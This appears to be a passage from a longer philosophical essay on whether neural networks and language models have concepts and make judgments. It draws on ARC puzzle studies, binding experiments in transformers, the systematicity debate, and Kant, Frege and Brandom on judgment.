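In 2019 the engineer François Chollet published puzzles that make it harder to succeed through long training on one class. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, contains a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection that uses several puzzles to test each of 16 ideas, such as inside and outside or same and different.

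Early language models did badly on these puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people scored 91 per cent on ConceptARC, the program that had won an ARC puzzle competition scored 52 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 25 per cent. Models have since caught up. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the official tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the original type of puzzle. The foundation's newest version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own features for managing context.

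A correct grid does not by itself show that a model has found the general rule, so Beger, Yi and colleagues also asked models to state the rule in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 test grids of ConceptARC, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. In this form, o3 produced the correct grid 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people on their first attempt.

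The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or one that did not fit them. In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and one human participant gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to rank the shapes by size, break ties by colour-code number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples, but the colour-code numbers were arbitrary, like the captions on the horse photographs, and the rule gave a wrong answer for the new grid.

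When the models could also run Python code, about 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini, and about 19 per cent of those from Claude, came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was about 7 per cent, or 9 per cent excluding rules the researchers could not classify. The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures instead of the digits that could mislead the models. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on the digits, but reply that others had cited models' success on grids coded this way as evidence that they reason with humanlike abstractions.

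Their preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, supports this reply. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", without otherwise changing the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, the original type of puzzle, the model's scores in two runs fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. A solver that had fully separated the rule from its notation should have lost very little, though the unfamiliar symbols may have made the grids harder to process.

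A model may state a rule other than the one it used to produce the grid, but here the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of cases. The judgments about what was intended are more debatable. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete magenta cells that touch a black region connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a local substitute for containment. But a region lies outside a closed shape if one can travel from it to the edge without crossing the shape, so the rule comes close to a definition of being outside. It would probably work on many shapes that look nothing alike, and so generalize further than the pigeons did.

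The incorrect rules are also relevant to Allen's test. In the runs with Python, o3 gave a rule that failed on the puzzle's own examples for 6 per cent of its correct grids and 36 per cent of its incorrect ones, or about one in seven answers overall. Checking these rules against the examples would have exposed them all, but the figures do not show how many other bad rules the model discarded before it answered.

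The pattern reversed when o3 received the puzzles as images. Only 29 per cent of its grids were correct, but 40 per cent of its rules were the intended ones. It often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. Counting correct answers can therefore also underestimate how often a system finds the intended rule.

### One rule, many cases

Giving a solver more cases is another way to find out what rule it has learned. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the freely downloadable models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

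If the model had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1 per cent of puzzles (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). So for some puzzles it did have a rule that worked on every grid. In most of the others, its rule covered only some of the cases, or it applied a good rule unreliably. Testing one grid per puzzle would not have distinguished these puzzles from the ones it had mastered.

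The model scored 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of a grid, its best result, but 36 per cent on those about same and different. Pepperberg also tested her parrot Alex on sameness, but her questions were simpler than these puzzles, so the scores do not show that the model is worse than Alex at judging sameness.

More examples can make a much smaller network reliable. Mondorf and colleagues trained one with about 18 million weights on the examples from all the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved every test grid in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58 per cent, far more than any of the large models. Reliability is therefore weaker evidence of a general idea when the solver has had many examples to learn from.

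Mondorf and colleagues also compared the activations of Qwen3.5-27B for different puzzles. In a middle layer, the activations for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together 73 per cent of the time than those for two puzzles that required different operations, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For puzzles that shared one of the 16 ideas, such as inside and outside, the figure was about 65 per cent. Restricting the comparison to puzzles that looked alike lowered the figure for operations by only about 2 points, so surface appearance does not explain most of the similarity. These activations carry information about the operation, but the researchers did not intervene on them and could not say whether the model uses that information.

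In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models five new tests on each of 400 original ARC puzzles. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids obeyed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. They scored 63 to 89 per cent on the standard task, but passed all five new tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles.

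Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. A model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). A fairer comparison in the study used one model, GPT-5.4, and 20 puzzles that it had passed in full. The model failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2 per cent with five rounds of a single test. Without the test of inventing pairs, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. These results are only weak evidence that a model can have a rule for one use and lack it for another.

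The judging test, which produced a clearer result, is a sorting task like the pigeons', except that the class consists of pairs of grids that obey a rule. On 50 new puzzles, the researchers made some wrong pairs by running slightly damaged versions of the program for the rule, and the models accepted between 0 and 23 per cent of these. Other wrong pairs contained errors that people had made while attempting the puzzle or had designed on purpose, and the models accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of those. Some of the human errors may fit another rule that the examples also allow, and the models mostly ran with little time to reason. Even so, a model could look like a good or a poor judge of the same rule depending on whether the errors came from damaged programs or from people.

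## Can networks recombine what they represent, as concepts are supposed to allow?

Most tests of sorting use one class at a time, so they can't show whether a system can combine its ideas in new ways. Someone who can think that the square is red and the circle is blue can surely also think that the square is blue and the circle is red. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this a requirement on thought, known as the *generality constraint*, under which anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. She must be able to think the new combinations, but she need not believe them or have considered them before.

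The constraint needs some limits. Someone can think that Ann is tall and that seven is prime, and it isn't a failing if she can't make sense of the thought that Ann is prime. *The generality of particular thought* therefore states the constraint for "some reasonable range" of properties and things. It argues against a strong version of the constraint and for a weaker one, so philosophers don't agree on how much recombination thought requires.

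### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn based an argument about neural networks on a similar observation. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought *systematicity* and argued that it needs an explanation. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, the explanation is easy, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. But one could build a network with a pattern of activation for John's loving Mary and none for Mary's loving John. So if every human mind is systematic, being a network can't be enough to explain why.

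Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks have states that represent things, but thought that networks lacked a *language of thought*, a system of inner symbols that combine according to rules. They started from a supposed fact about minds and asked what could produce it, whereas Evans's constraint is a condition that a state must meet to count as a thought.

*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma for *connectionism*, the view that networks of simple units explain the mind. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they have no alternative to the theory they wanted to replace.

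Only the first half of the dilemma threatens the claim that networks have concepts. A network that implemented a language of thought would have recombinable ideas, even if connectionism were then no longer a rival theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement one but did not say how to tell whether a particular network had, as Lovering and Pavlick (2022) point out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*.

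### Thinking about what is absent

Elisabeth Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) links recombination to a second requirement, that a thinker can recombine concepts without encountering the things they are about. An animal that can represent a snake only when it sees one has little opportunity to think of the snake as being somewhere else. By contrast, someone who thinks "if it were raining, I would take the bus" is thinking about rain when it isn't raining.

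Shea (2022) explains that experiments tend to miss this ability because researchers design them so that participants respond to a stimulus, and so they mostly study categorisation. He considers it just as important that people use concepts to work out what to do, or what is true, when nothing in front of them prompts the thought.

This resembles Newen and Bartels's condition of independence from the stimulus. Image classifiers fail that condition, and it is hard to apply to language models because their prompts are stimuli too. A language model would come closer to what Camp wants if it could introduce an idea not named in the prompt and combine it with others.

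### Why adding vectors is not enough

Networks represent many things at once by adding vectors together, and addition loses the information that Evans's constraint is about. Take a separate direction for each of four properties:

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), square = (0, 0, 1, 0), circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

A red square with a blue circle gives the sum (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a blue square with a red circle. More dimensions would not help, because the order of addition never matters. This is the binding problem, in which the vector shows which properties are present but not which belong together. Galton's composites likewise did not show which moustaches went with which spectacles.

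In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed using *tensor products*. Instead of adding the vector for a colour to the vector for a shape, one multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second and arranges the results in a grid. With red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1) for the rows, and square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1) for the columns, the two scenes are now different:

| Scene | Square | Circle |
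|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle: red row | 1 | 0 |
| Red square and blue circle: blue row | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square and red circle: red row | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square and red circle: blue row | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the grid by the vector for square picks out the first column, which gives the square's colour. In the first scene the result is (1, 0), or red, and in the second it is (0, 1), or blue. The method also works for other vectors, provided the shape vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

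The representations this method produces grow quickly. If colours and shapes each take 1,000 numbers, their product takes a million, and binding in a size as well takes a billion. The method can also lose track of which properties belong to the same object, depending on what is bound to what. Suppose a scene contains a large red square and a small blue square. If colours and sizes are both bound to shapes, the column for "square" contains red, blue, large and small, so the grid doesn't record which colour the large square is. Binding each property to a marker for its object avoids this, because red and large then go with the first object and blue and small with the second.

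*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several proposed answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and says it is generally unclear whether such models answer them. In any case, a design that can bind does not show that a network learns to bind without having that ability built in.

### Binding in language models

Transformers learn something like a marker for each object. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts that, for example, place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To identify Bob's city, a model has to link Bob to Thailand and Alice to France. Feng and Steinhardt made up these pairs, so the model can't have stored them in its weights during training and must represent them in its activations.

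They proposed that the model adds a tag to each item, which they call a *binding ID*. Alice and France get the first tag, and Bob and Thailand get the second:

Alice + t₁, France + t₁, Bob + t₂, Thailand + t₂

If the model then added these four vectors together, the ambiguity would return, because the sum would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand instead. Tags work because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. It can answer a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his.

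The researchers tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta. They estimated the difference between the tags by averaging activations over 500 samples. Then they added it to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second, which should exchange the tags and leave the countries unchanged. Without this change, the model answered 99 per cent of questions about the first person correctly and 100 per cent of those about the second. With it, the figures fell to 0 and 3 per cent. A model choosing between the two countries at random would have scored about 50 per cent, so scores this low mean that the answers had switched. Exchanging the people's tags had the same effect. Exchanging both the countries' and the people's tags restored the original answers, with scores of 97 and 99 per cent, and random changes of the same size did almost nothing.

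This is close to a direct test of Evans's constraint. The model represented Alice as living in Paris and Bob as living in Bangkok, and changing only the tags made it answer as if they had swapped cities. It used the same representations of the people and places in both cases, so it did not need a new pattern for each combination.

The tags are also fairly general. In a version with three people, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from the original task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags from the original task, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit, 71 per cent with tags from one about coloured shapes, but only 47 per cent with tags from one about short biographies. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, and guessing would give 33. The method worked better in larger models, and in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

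### Longer lists

Two or three pairs are an easy case. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on lists of up to 20 groups. Earlier research had suggested that models find an answer by its place in the list, for instance by looking up whatever belongs to the second person.

Their experiment used pairs of texts. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second text, copied its activations at the last word of the question, and put them into the run on the first. The model's new answer shows what the copied activations carried:

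- *Jam* means that they carried a place in the list, since Ann comes second in the second text and Joe's jam comes second in the first.
- *Ale* means that they carried the name Ann, which the model then looked up in the first text.
- *Pie* means that they already carried a pointer to the answer in the second text.

For groups at the beginning and end of a list of 20, a group's position in the list determined the answer. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The models relied more on the name or the pointer for these middle groups. A formula combining position, name and pointer agreed 95 per cent with the models' probabilities for the next word.

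The tags that Feng and Steinhardt found therefore explain only part of how the models bind items. We can still describe the models as binding the right items together, but by several overlapping methods instead of one rule. A symbolic program with a table of names and drinks would answer a question about the tenth person as easily as one about the first. People would not, because they too remember the beginning and end of a list best, so a weakness in the middle is a poor reason to deny that a system has concepts.

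### Four tests for concepts

Fodor required more of concepts than binding. Lovering and Pavlick turned several of his later criteria into tests like those programmers run on software. They made synthetic pictures of 18 kinds, with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each kind combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge types. A dax, for example, was always a horizontal row of smooth ovals. They tested five image networks, three already trained on other pictures. They then trained small linear classifiers on the networks' outputs to name the kinds and to detect the separate properties.

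| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change one property of a picture, keep the rest, and check the name | About 98 per cent correct |
| Sameness across contexts | Train a probe for a property on some kinds and try it on others | About 75 per cent when the probe had seen one kind per property, and better when it had seen many |
| Modularity | Remove one property from the activations and look for the others | Mostly passed |
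| Causality | Remove one property and check whether the names suffer accordingly | Failed by every network |

The first three results are encouraging. A probe for "vertical" trained on ovals usually worked on rectangles too, as one would expect if the network represented "vertical" the same way in both. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that reasoning depends on using the same representation in different contexts. Suppose a thinker knows that turtles are slower than rabbits and that rabbits are slower than Ferraris. To conclude from this that turtles are slower than Ferraris, the thinker has to use the same idea of rabbits in both premises, not merely similar ideas.

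The networks failed the test of whether they use a concept's parts to name it. If being a dax consists partly in having a horizontal layout, removing the representation of layout should leave the system unable to tell a dax from a "slup", which differs only in layout. But after the removal, the classifier for names could still tell the layouts apart far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "dax" as a single unit alongside its parts, and that the names depend on that unit. In that case the parts would be represented but not used for naming, much as a person might recognise a friend's face without using the knowledge that the friend has brown eyes.

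Another possible explanation is that the method deleted only the strongest direction for each property, while the names depended on weaker ones. Deleting more directions damaged everything, including properties the researchers meant to preserve. They also looked for signs that the parts appear in earlier layers and combine later. Networks did tend to recognise the kinds only after the parts, but the two sorts of classifier made different mistakes on individual pictures until the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, and they stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for having Fodor's kind of concept. A dax is only a list of properties, so the order of its parts doesn't matter as it does in "John loves Mary".

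In Harding's terms, these networks carried information about the parts, but nobody had shown that they used it. Feng and Steinhardt's experiment gives stronger evidence of use, because altering the tags changed the answers in the predicted way.

### Words and the ideas behind them

A sceptic could still say that language models recombine words instead of ideas. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) found that models of the time captured human concepts to some extent but were still far from matching people. Later work gives more reason to think that models represent something besides words.

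Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models descriptions and asked for the word each one described. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" share no words, but both should lead to "moon". LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only on text, gave exactly the right word 80 per cent of the time with one worked example to show the format, and 89 per cent of the time with 24 examples. Scrambling the word order of the descriptions made its answers worse, so it was using more than the words' separate associations.

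This is some evidence of the independence Camp asks for, since the word "moon" never appears in the description. But the description still prompts the word, and supplying a word falls short of using the idea in a further thought.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the activations behind these answers were similar for ideas that people judge similar. On a standard list of word pairs, similarity between activations had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgments, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's activations predicted 52 per cent of their choices. Guessing would predict 33 per cent, and differences between people limit any prediction to about 68 per cent. The model did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture, which text describes poorly.

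Similar objects also form groups within larger groups. When the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions, animals and food made separate clusters, and natural things lay apart from manufactured ones. Some placements were odd. For example, parts of the human body lay closer to manufactured things than non-human animals did. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average matched people's choice of category for 91 per cent of the objects.

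That last result says less about concepts than it might seem to, because a nearest-average rule is exactly how a generic image would sort things. A general idea of dogs should also let a thinker carry over what she knows about animals. Activation space could be laid out to allow this. For instance, let

animal = (1, 0), dog = (1, 1), cat = (1, −1)

Changing a dog into a cat reverses the second number and leaves the first unchanged, so a later layer that responds to the first number would treat both as animals. Clusters alone don't show that a model has such a layout or uses it. To find out, one would have to change the "animal" part and see whether the model's answers changed for both dogs and cats.

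Xu and colleagues found that, among 67 models, those that performed better on the dictionary task arranged ideas more alike. Models whose arrangement was closer to that of LLaMA3-70B also did better on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But the researchers did not alter the arrangement to see whether performance changed, and more capable models may simply do better on all of these measures. They acknowledge that models do not necessarily use these representations when writing ordinary text, and suggest that this could be why models sometimes combine ideas badly.

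In 2025 researchers reported features in models that are active for the same idea in different languages. A feature that responds to smallness in English, French and Chinese can't be tied to the English word "small", which counts against the view that models have only associations between words. The finding doesn't show whether the feature combines freely with others, because a blend formed from texts in several languages could also be shared between those languages.

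### Facts learned in one direction

The *reversal curse* is the best-known case of language models failing to recombine what they have learned. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. For example, it might learn from many texts that a little-known composer wrote a certain opera, always with the composer's name first, and then fail to say who wrote the opera.

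This happens because training makes the opera's title more probable after the composer's name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the title unless the model has stored the fact in a form that works in both directions. A person who learned that Ann is the new director could normally say who the new director is.

The reversal curse doesn't show that the model violates the generality constraint, because the constraint is about what a thinker can think rather than what a model can retrieve. If the fact is in the prompt, a model can usually answer from either end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked their models about every item in a group, including items that come before the one in the question. "Who loves tea?" is the harder direction for a transformer, because it computes the vector for "Tim" before it reaches "tea" and so can't add the tea to that vector. The pointer they found seems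 to solve this problem. These models, released in 2024, therefore have the means to represent the fact in both directions, even though a model's weights may hold a fact in only one.

Newer models that write out their reasoning could also avoid the reversal curse. Asked about the opera, such a model could list composers and check what each of them wrote. This would improve the answer without changing how the weights store the fact, so a correct answer from a reasoning model is poor evidence that the curse has gone. The curse still matters for the claim that models have general knowledge, because someone who could recall what she knew about a composer only when she heard his name would have an oddly limited grasp of it.

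### Do people meet the constraint?

People fail in similar ways. Most can recite the alphabet but hesitate when asked which letter comes before "q", and many have to start again from an earlier letter. They lose track of who loves what in a list of twenty. When Lovering and Pavlick asked 150 people to name daxes and blicks, the majority answer matched the official one only 63 per cent of the time. Such failures are therefore not enough to show that networks lack concepts, unless people lack them too.

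The usual defence of people is that they have the ability but lack the memory, time or eyesight to exercise it. In the naming task, for example, people often could not see whether an edge was fuzzy. This defence is sound only if removing the obstacle removes the failure. Someone who can't recall which letter comes before "q" can read it off a written alphabet, and she has no difficulty thinking that "p" comes before "q".

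The same defence applies to networks when their failures pass the same check. The reversal curse passes fairly well, since putting the fact in the prompt largely removes the failure. Errors in the middle of a long list also pass, because the models bind the same kinds of items correctly in short lists. The failure on causality is different, because no memory limit or poor eyesight explains why a network would still tell daxes from slups after losing the property that distinguishes them. It is still uncertain whether the network or the method used to remove the property was at fault.

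If the weaker version of Evans's constraint is right, a thinker can have concepts and still be unable to form some combinations of them. A state that recombines only within some range of tasks can then reasonably be called a *partial concept*. The tags in language models fit this description well. In short texts about people and countries, exchanging the tags reverses nearly all the answers. Tags taken from the tasks about fruits and shapes also work in these texts, though less well than the texts' own tags, and tags taken from biographies work poorly. Exchanging the tags changed the answers while the words stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the open models of 2023 and 2024 have only associations between words.

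The case for full concepts is weaker. Full concepts require the same representation to take part in many kinds of thought, including inferences and suppositions, but the binding experiments mostly test one simple relation at a time. For the image networks that Lovering and Pavlick tested, the evidence supports separable features but does not show that the networks compose anything from them. FastText, which has one fixed vector per word, best fits the description of word-bound association. The largest current models may well recombine ideas more reliably than LLaMA-30B did, but good answers alone would not show that they do it with concepts, just as a correct grid does not show that a model found the right rule.

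## What turns a concept into a judgment, and does a classifier make one?

A person can combine ideas in new ways without believing any of the resulting thoughts. To judge, she must also take one of them to be true or false. Philosophers disagree about what this involves, so their accounts imply different requirements for a machine that judges.

### Kant on concepts and judging

Logicians before Kant started with terms such as "dog" and "animal", joined terms into judgments, and joined judgments into inferences. As Brandom (2006) explains in *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality*, Kant took the whole judgment as basic and explained concepts by what they contribute to it. Kant held that the understanding can use concepts only to judge by means of them, and he called concepts predicates of possible judgments. On this view, nothing has to turn a concept into a judgment, because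 an idea that could not be used in a judgment would not be a concept.

Kant also thought that logicians had defined judgment badly, as a relation between two concepts. The definition doesn't fit "if it rains, the ground gets wet", which relates two judgments, and it doesn't say what the relation is. In his own account, the word "is" marks a claim about the object. Someone who says that she feels pressure whenever she carries a certain stone reports what goes together in her experience. If she says that the stone is heavy, she claims that the weight belongs to the stone, whoever carries it. Kant traced this claim to the *unity of apperception*, by which all of a person's representations belong to one self-aware subject who can attach "I think" to each of them.

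To meet Kant's standard, a machine would therefore have to distinguish features that merely occur together in its input, however regularly, from features that belong together in an object. The classifier that recognised horses by a caption shows that a network can label images correctly without making this distinction.

### Brentano on accepting and rejecting

Franz Brentano, whose *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) brought the medieval notion of intentionality back into philosophy, denied that judging consists in joining ideas. A person who thinks of a green tree has joined green to tree but has not yet judged anything. She can also judge without joining ideas, as when she judges that there is a tree. She then accepts the tree without adding existence to it as a second idea.

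Brentano rewrote the traditional forms of judgment to fit this account. To judge that some man is sick is to accept a sick man, and to judge that no stone is alive is to reject a living stone. Even "all men are mortal" becomes the rejection of an immortal man.

On Brentano's account, a mere presentation and a judgment can have the same object and differ only in the thinker's stance. Acceptance and rejection are opposites, so rejecting something differs from accepting it weakly. To make a judgment, a machine would need to be able to accept a content, reject it, or merely present it. Because the content could be as simple as "dog", this account is the easiest of the four for a classifier to satisfy.

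### Frege on unasserted thoughts

The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished grasping a thought, acknowledging its truth, and making that acknowledgement known to others. Only the second is judging, and the third is assertion. The following inference shows why he kept them apart:

1. If it is a dog, it barks.
2. It is a dog.
3. So it barks.

The speaker does not assert that the animal is a dog until the second line. The inference is valid only if "it is a dog" has the same content in both lines, so asserting the thought cannot be part of its content. Kant had similarly noticed that someone who says "if there is perfect justice, the wicked are punished" asserts only the connection between the two claims and leaves open whether there is any perfect justice.

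Brandom uses such cases against the older theory that judging is predicating, or applying a general term to a thing. If the speaker predicates "dog" of the animal in the first line, she does so without judging it to be a dog, so predicating is not judging. If she doesn't predicate it there, the two lines do not share a thought, and the inference is invalid.

Peter Geach turned the point into a test of whether an expression can appear in an if-clause. "Shut the door" cannot, because its grammar marks it as a command. "He is happy" can, so it has a content of its own, even if people sometimes say it to congratulate someone. To judge in Frege's sense, a machine would need a state whose content is the same whether the machine takes something to be so or only supposes it.

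Philosophers also disagree about whether supposing could exist without judging. Brandom attributes to Fodor and Dretske the view that a mind first has representations with contents and then puts some of them into a "belief box". He reads Frege as holding the reverse, that to entertain a thought is to endorse conditionals about it, such as what would follow if it were true. On this reading, a system that endorsed nothing would have no thoughts to entertain. Brandom does not argue for either side in this essay. The view he attributes to Frege looks circular, because the conditional already contains the thought in unasserted form. A defender could answer that endorsing a conditional is just being ready to draw the inference.

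Interpretability researchers usually work as the belief-box view suggests, looking for a state that represents a property and leaving the question of belief for later. If the reversed view is right, they cannot show that a state has the content of a thought unless they also find something the system takes to be true.

### Brandom on responsibility

Brandom thinks Kant's deepest idea was that people are responsible for their judgments. To judge is to take on a commitment that others can assess. Someone who judges that an animal is a fox may not also judge that it is a rabbit, although another person may. The "I think" marks who is responsible for the judgment, and whether she is right depends on the animal. She must also give reasons if someone challenges her, which connects judging with the inferences that Brandom's parrot could not make.

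Judging, in Brandom's sense, takes more than being able to be wrong. A thermometer can be wrong, but nobody expects it to defend its reading or withdraw it when another thermometer disagrees. A machine that judged would have to keep its commitments consistent, accept what follows from them and give reasons for them. The machine itself, not its owner, would also have to be responsible for giving those reasons.

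### A classifier's 0.84

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a photograph the scores 3, 1 and 0. The usual final step, known as *softmax*, turns these into probabilities:

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| Cat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| Car | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The shares add up to 1 (apart from rounding) whatever the input is, so one label must get at least a third even if the photograph shows only random noise.

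Softmax also depends only on the gaps between the scores, not on their general level. Subtracting 3 from each gives 0, −2 and −3, and the shares are still 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Before the subtraction, "dog" has a positive score. Afterwards its score is 0, and it wins only because the scores for "cat" and "car" are negative. An input of noise could produce the same shares, as long as the gaps between its scores were the same.

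The gaps can also change for irrelevant reasons. In a network whose units only compute weighted sums, without added constants, and set negative results to zero, doubling every pixel value doubles every score. Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises the probability for "dog" to 0.98, even though the picture shows nothing new about the animal.

One could still argue that 0.84 is a degree of belief. Training rewards probabilities that match how often each label is right, so among pictures like those in training, about 84 per cent of those given this number may really show dogs. Someone could use it to set the odds for a bet. But the network was trained only on pictures of a dog, a cat or a car, so the number is at best an estimate of how likely "dog" is *if* one of those three labels is correct, and none of them is correct for a photograph of noise.

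A degree of belief should also fit with other beliefs, but adding the label "animal" with a score of 4 would cut the share for "dog" from 0.84 to 0.26. A person who knew that dogs are animals would not become less confident that something was a dog just because someone offered her the word "animal".

The number is not yet a judgment in Frege's sense either. A person can judge that something is a dog, or that it is probably a dog, and in both cases she takes a whole thought to be true. The classifier comes closest to judging when the program selects the label with the largest share. It would select "dog" at 0.84, and also at 0.36 if the other two labels had 0.32 each.

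### What an option to abstain adds

A program can withhold a label when its highest probability is too low. The threshold depends on penalties set by engineers rather than by the network. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label and 0.1 for abstaining. If the label has a probability of 0.84, the expected penalty for answering is 0.16, so the program should abstain. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3, it should answer. The same probability leads the program to accept the label in one case but not the other, so the probability alone cannot be the acceptance.

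Another method is to add a fourth label, "none of these". If this label had a score of 2, it would receive 24 per cent and "dog" would fall to 64 per cent. If the training pictures include noise, the classifier can learn to give noise this label. But to say that a picture shows none of the three is to make a claim that can be false, which someone who suspends judgment does not do.

Engineers can also replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the score. Three scores of −4 then give about 0.02 each, so all the outputs can be low at once. Three scores of 0 give 0.5 each. Outputs near 1 and 0 could correspond to Brentano's acceptance and rejection, and outputs near 0.5 to something in between, though 0.5 may mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there is none.

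Unlike an ordinary classifier, one that can abstain can leave a question open instead of answering it. This is not sufficient for judgment, because many thermostats also have a range of temperatures in which they turn on neither the heating nor the cooling. A classifier with separate outputs and a threshold has the form of Brentano's two stances, acceptance and rejection. To say that it accepts or rejects anything, we would need the result to have some further use beyond printing a label or moving a switch.

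### Judging machines

In *Judging Machines*, Schubbach (2019) uses Kant's analysis of judgment to argue for a more generous description of deep networks. His case rests on a contrast with ordinary programs, whose outputs we can explain and justify by citing the procedure somebody wrote. Training determines what a deep network does, and its computations are hard to explain, so no written procedure can justify its outputs. He concludes that these outputs need a new form of justification and turns to Kant's theory of knowledge to specify it.

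Kant's remarks on the *power of judgment*, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule, make it reasonable to compare classification with judgment. He argued that no rule could supply this ability, because one would need judgment to apply that rule as well. A doctor may know many medical rules and still misapply them, and she improves her judgment by practicing with examples. A classifier also learns from examples to do something that nobody could write down as rules.

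In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished *determining* judgment, in which we place a case under a rule we already have, from *reflecting* judgment, in which we look for a rule to fit a given case. A trained classifier does something like the first when it assigns one of its fixed labels. Training is a little like the second, since it starts from cases and arrives at a way of grouping them, but the people who labelled the training pictures had already chosen the groups.

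However, the need for justification doesn't by itself mean that a network makes judgments. People also need grounds for trusting a sniffer dog or a new blood test, which they get by checking its record. On Brandom's account, whoever makes a judgment is responsible for justifying it. If that responsibility falls on the engineers and users, the network does work that people otherwise use judgment to do, but the people who accept its outputs make the judgments.

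### Does the output have the form of a judgment?

Kant sorted judgments under four headings: quantity, quality, relation and modality. Quantity is whether a judgment is universal, particular or singular, as in "all dogs", "some dogs" and "this dog". Quality is whether it affirms or denies something, and relation is whether it is simple, conditional or disjunctive. Modality is whether it presents something as possible, actual or necessary. In *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, Seo (2024) tries unsuccessfully to place a classifier's output under each heading.

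If a network is trained to output 1 for a face and 0 otherwise, a 1 could mean that this image has a human face or that all images of this type do. A 0 could be a denial that there is a human face or an affirmation that there is a non-human one, which Kant counted as different forms of judgment. When a classifier for dogs, cats and cars outputs "dog", that might be a simple judgment. It might also result from a conditional about learned features, or from ruling out cats and cars without any idea of a dog. Seo concludes that different forms of judgment overlap in such outputs.

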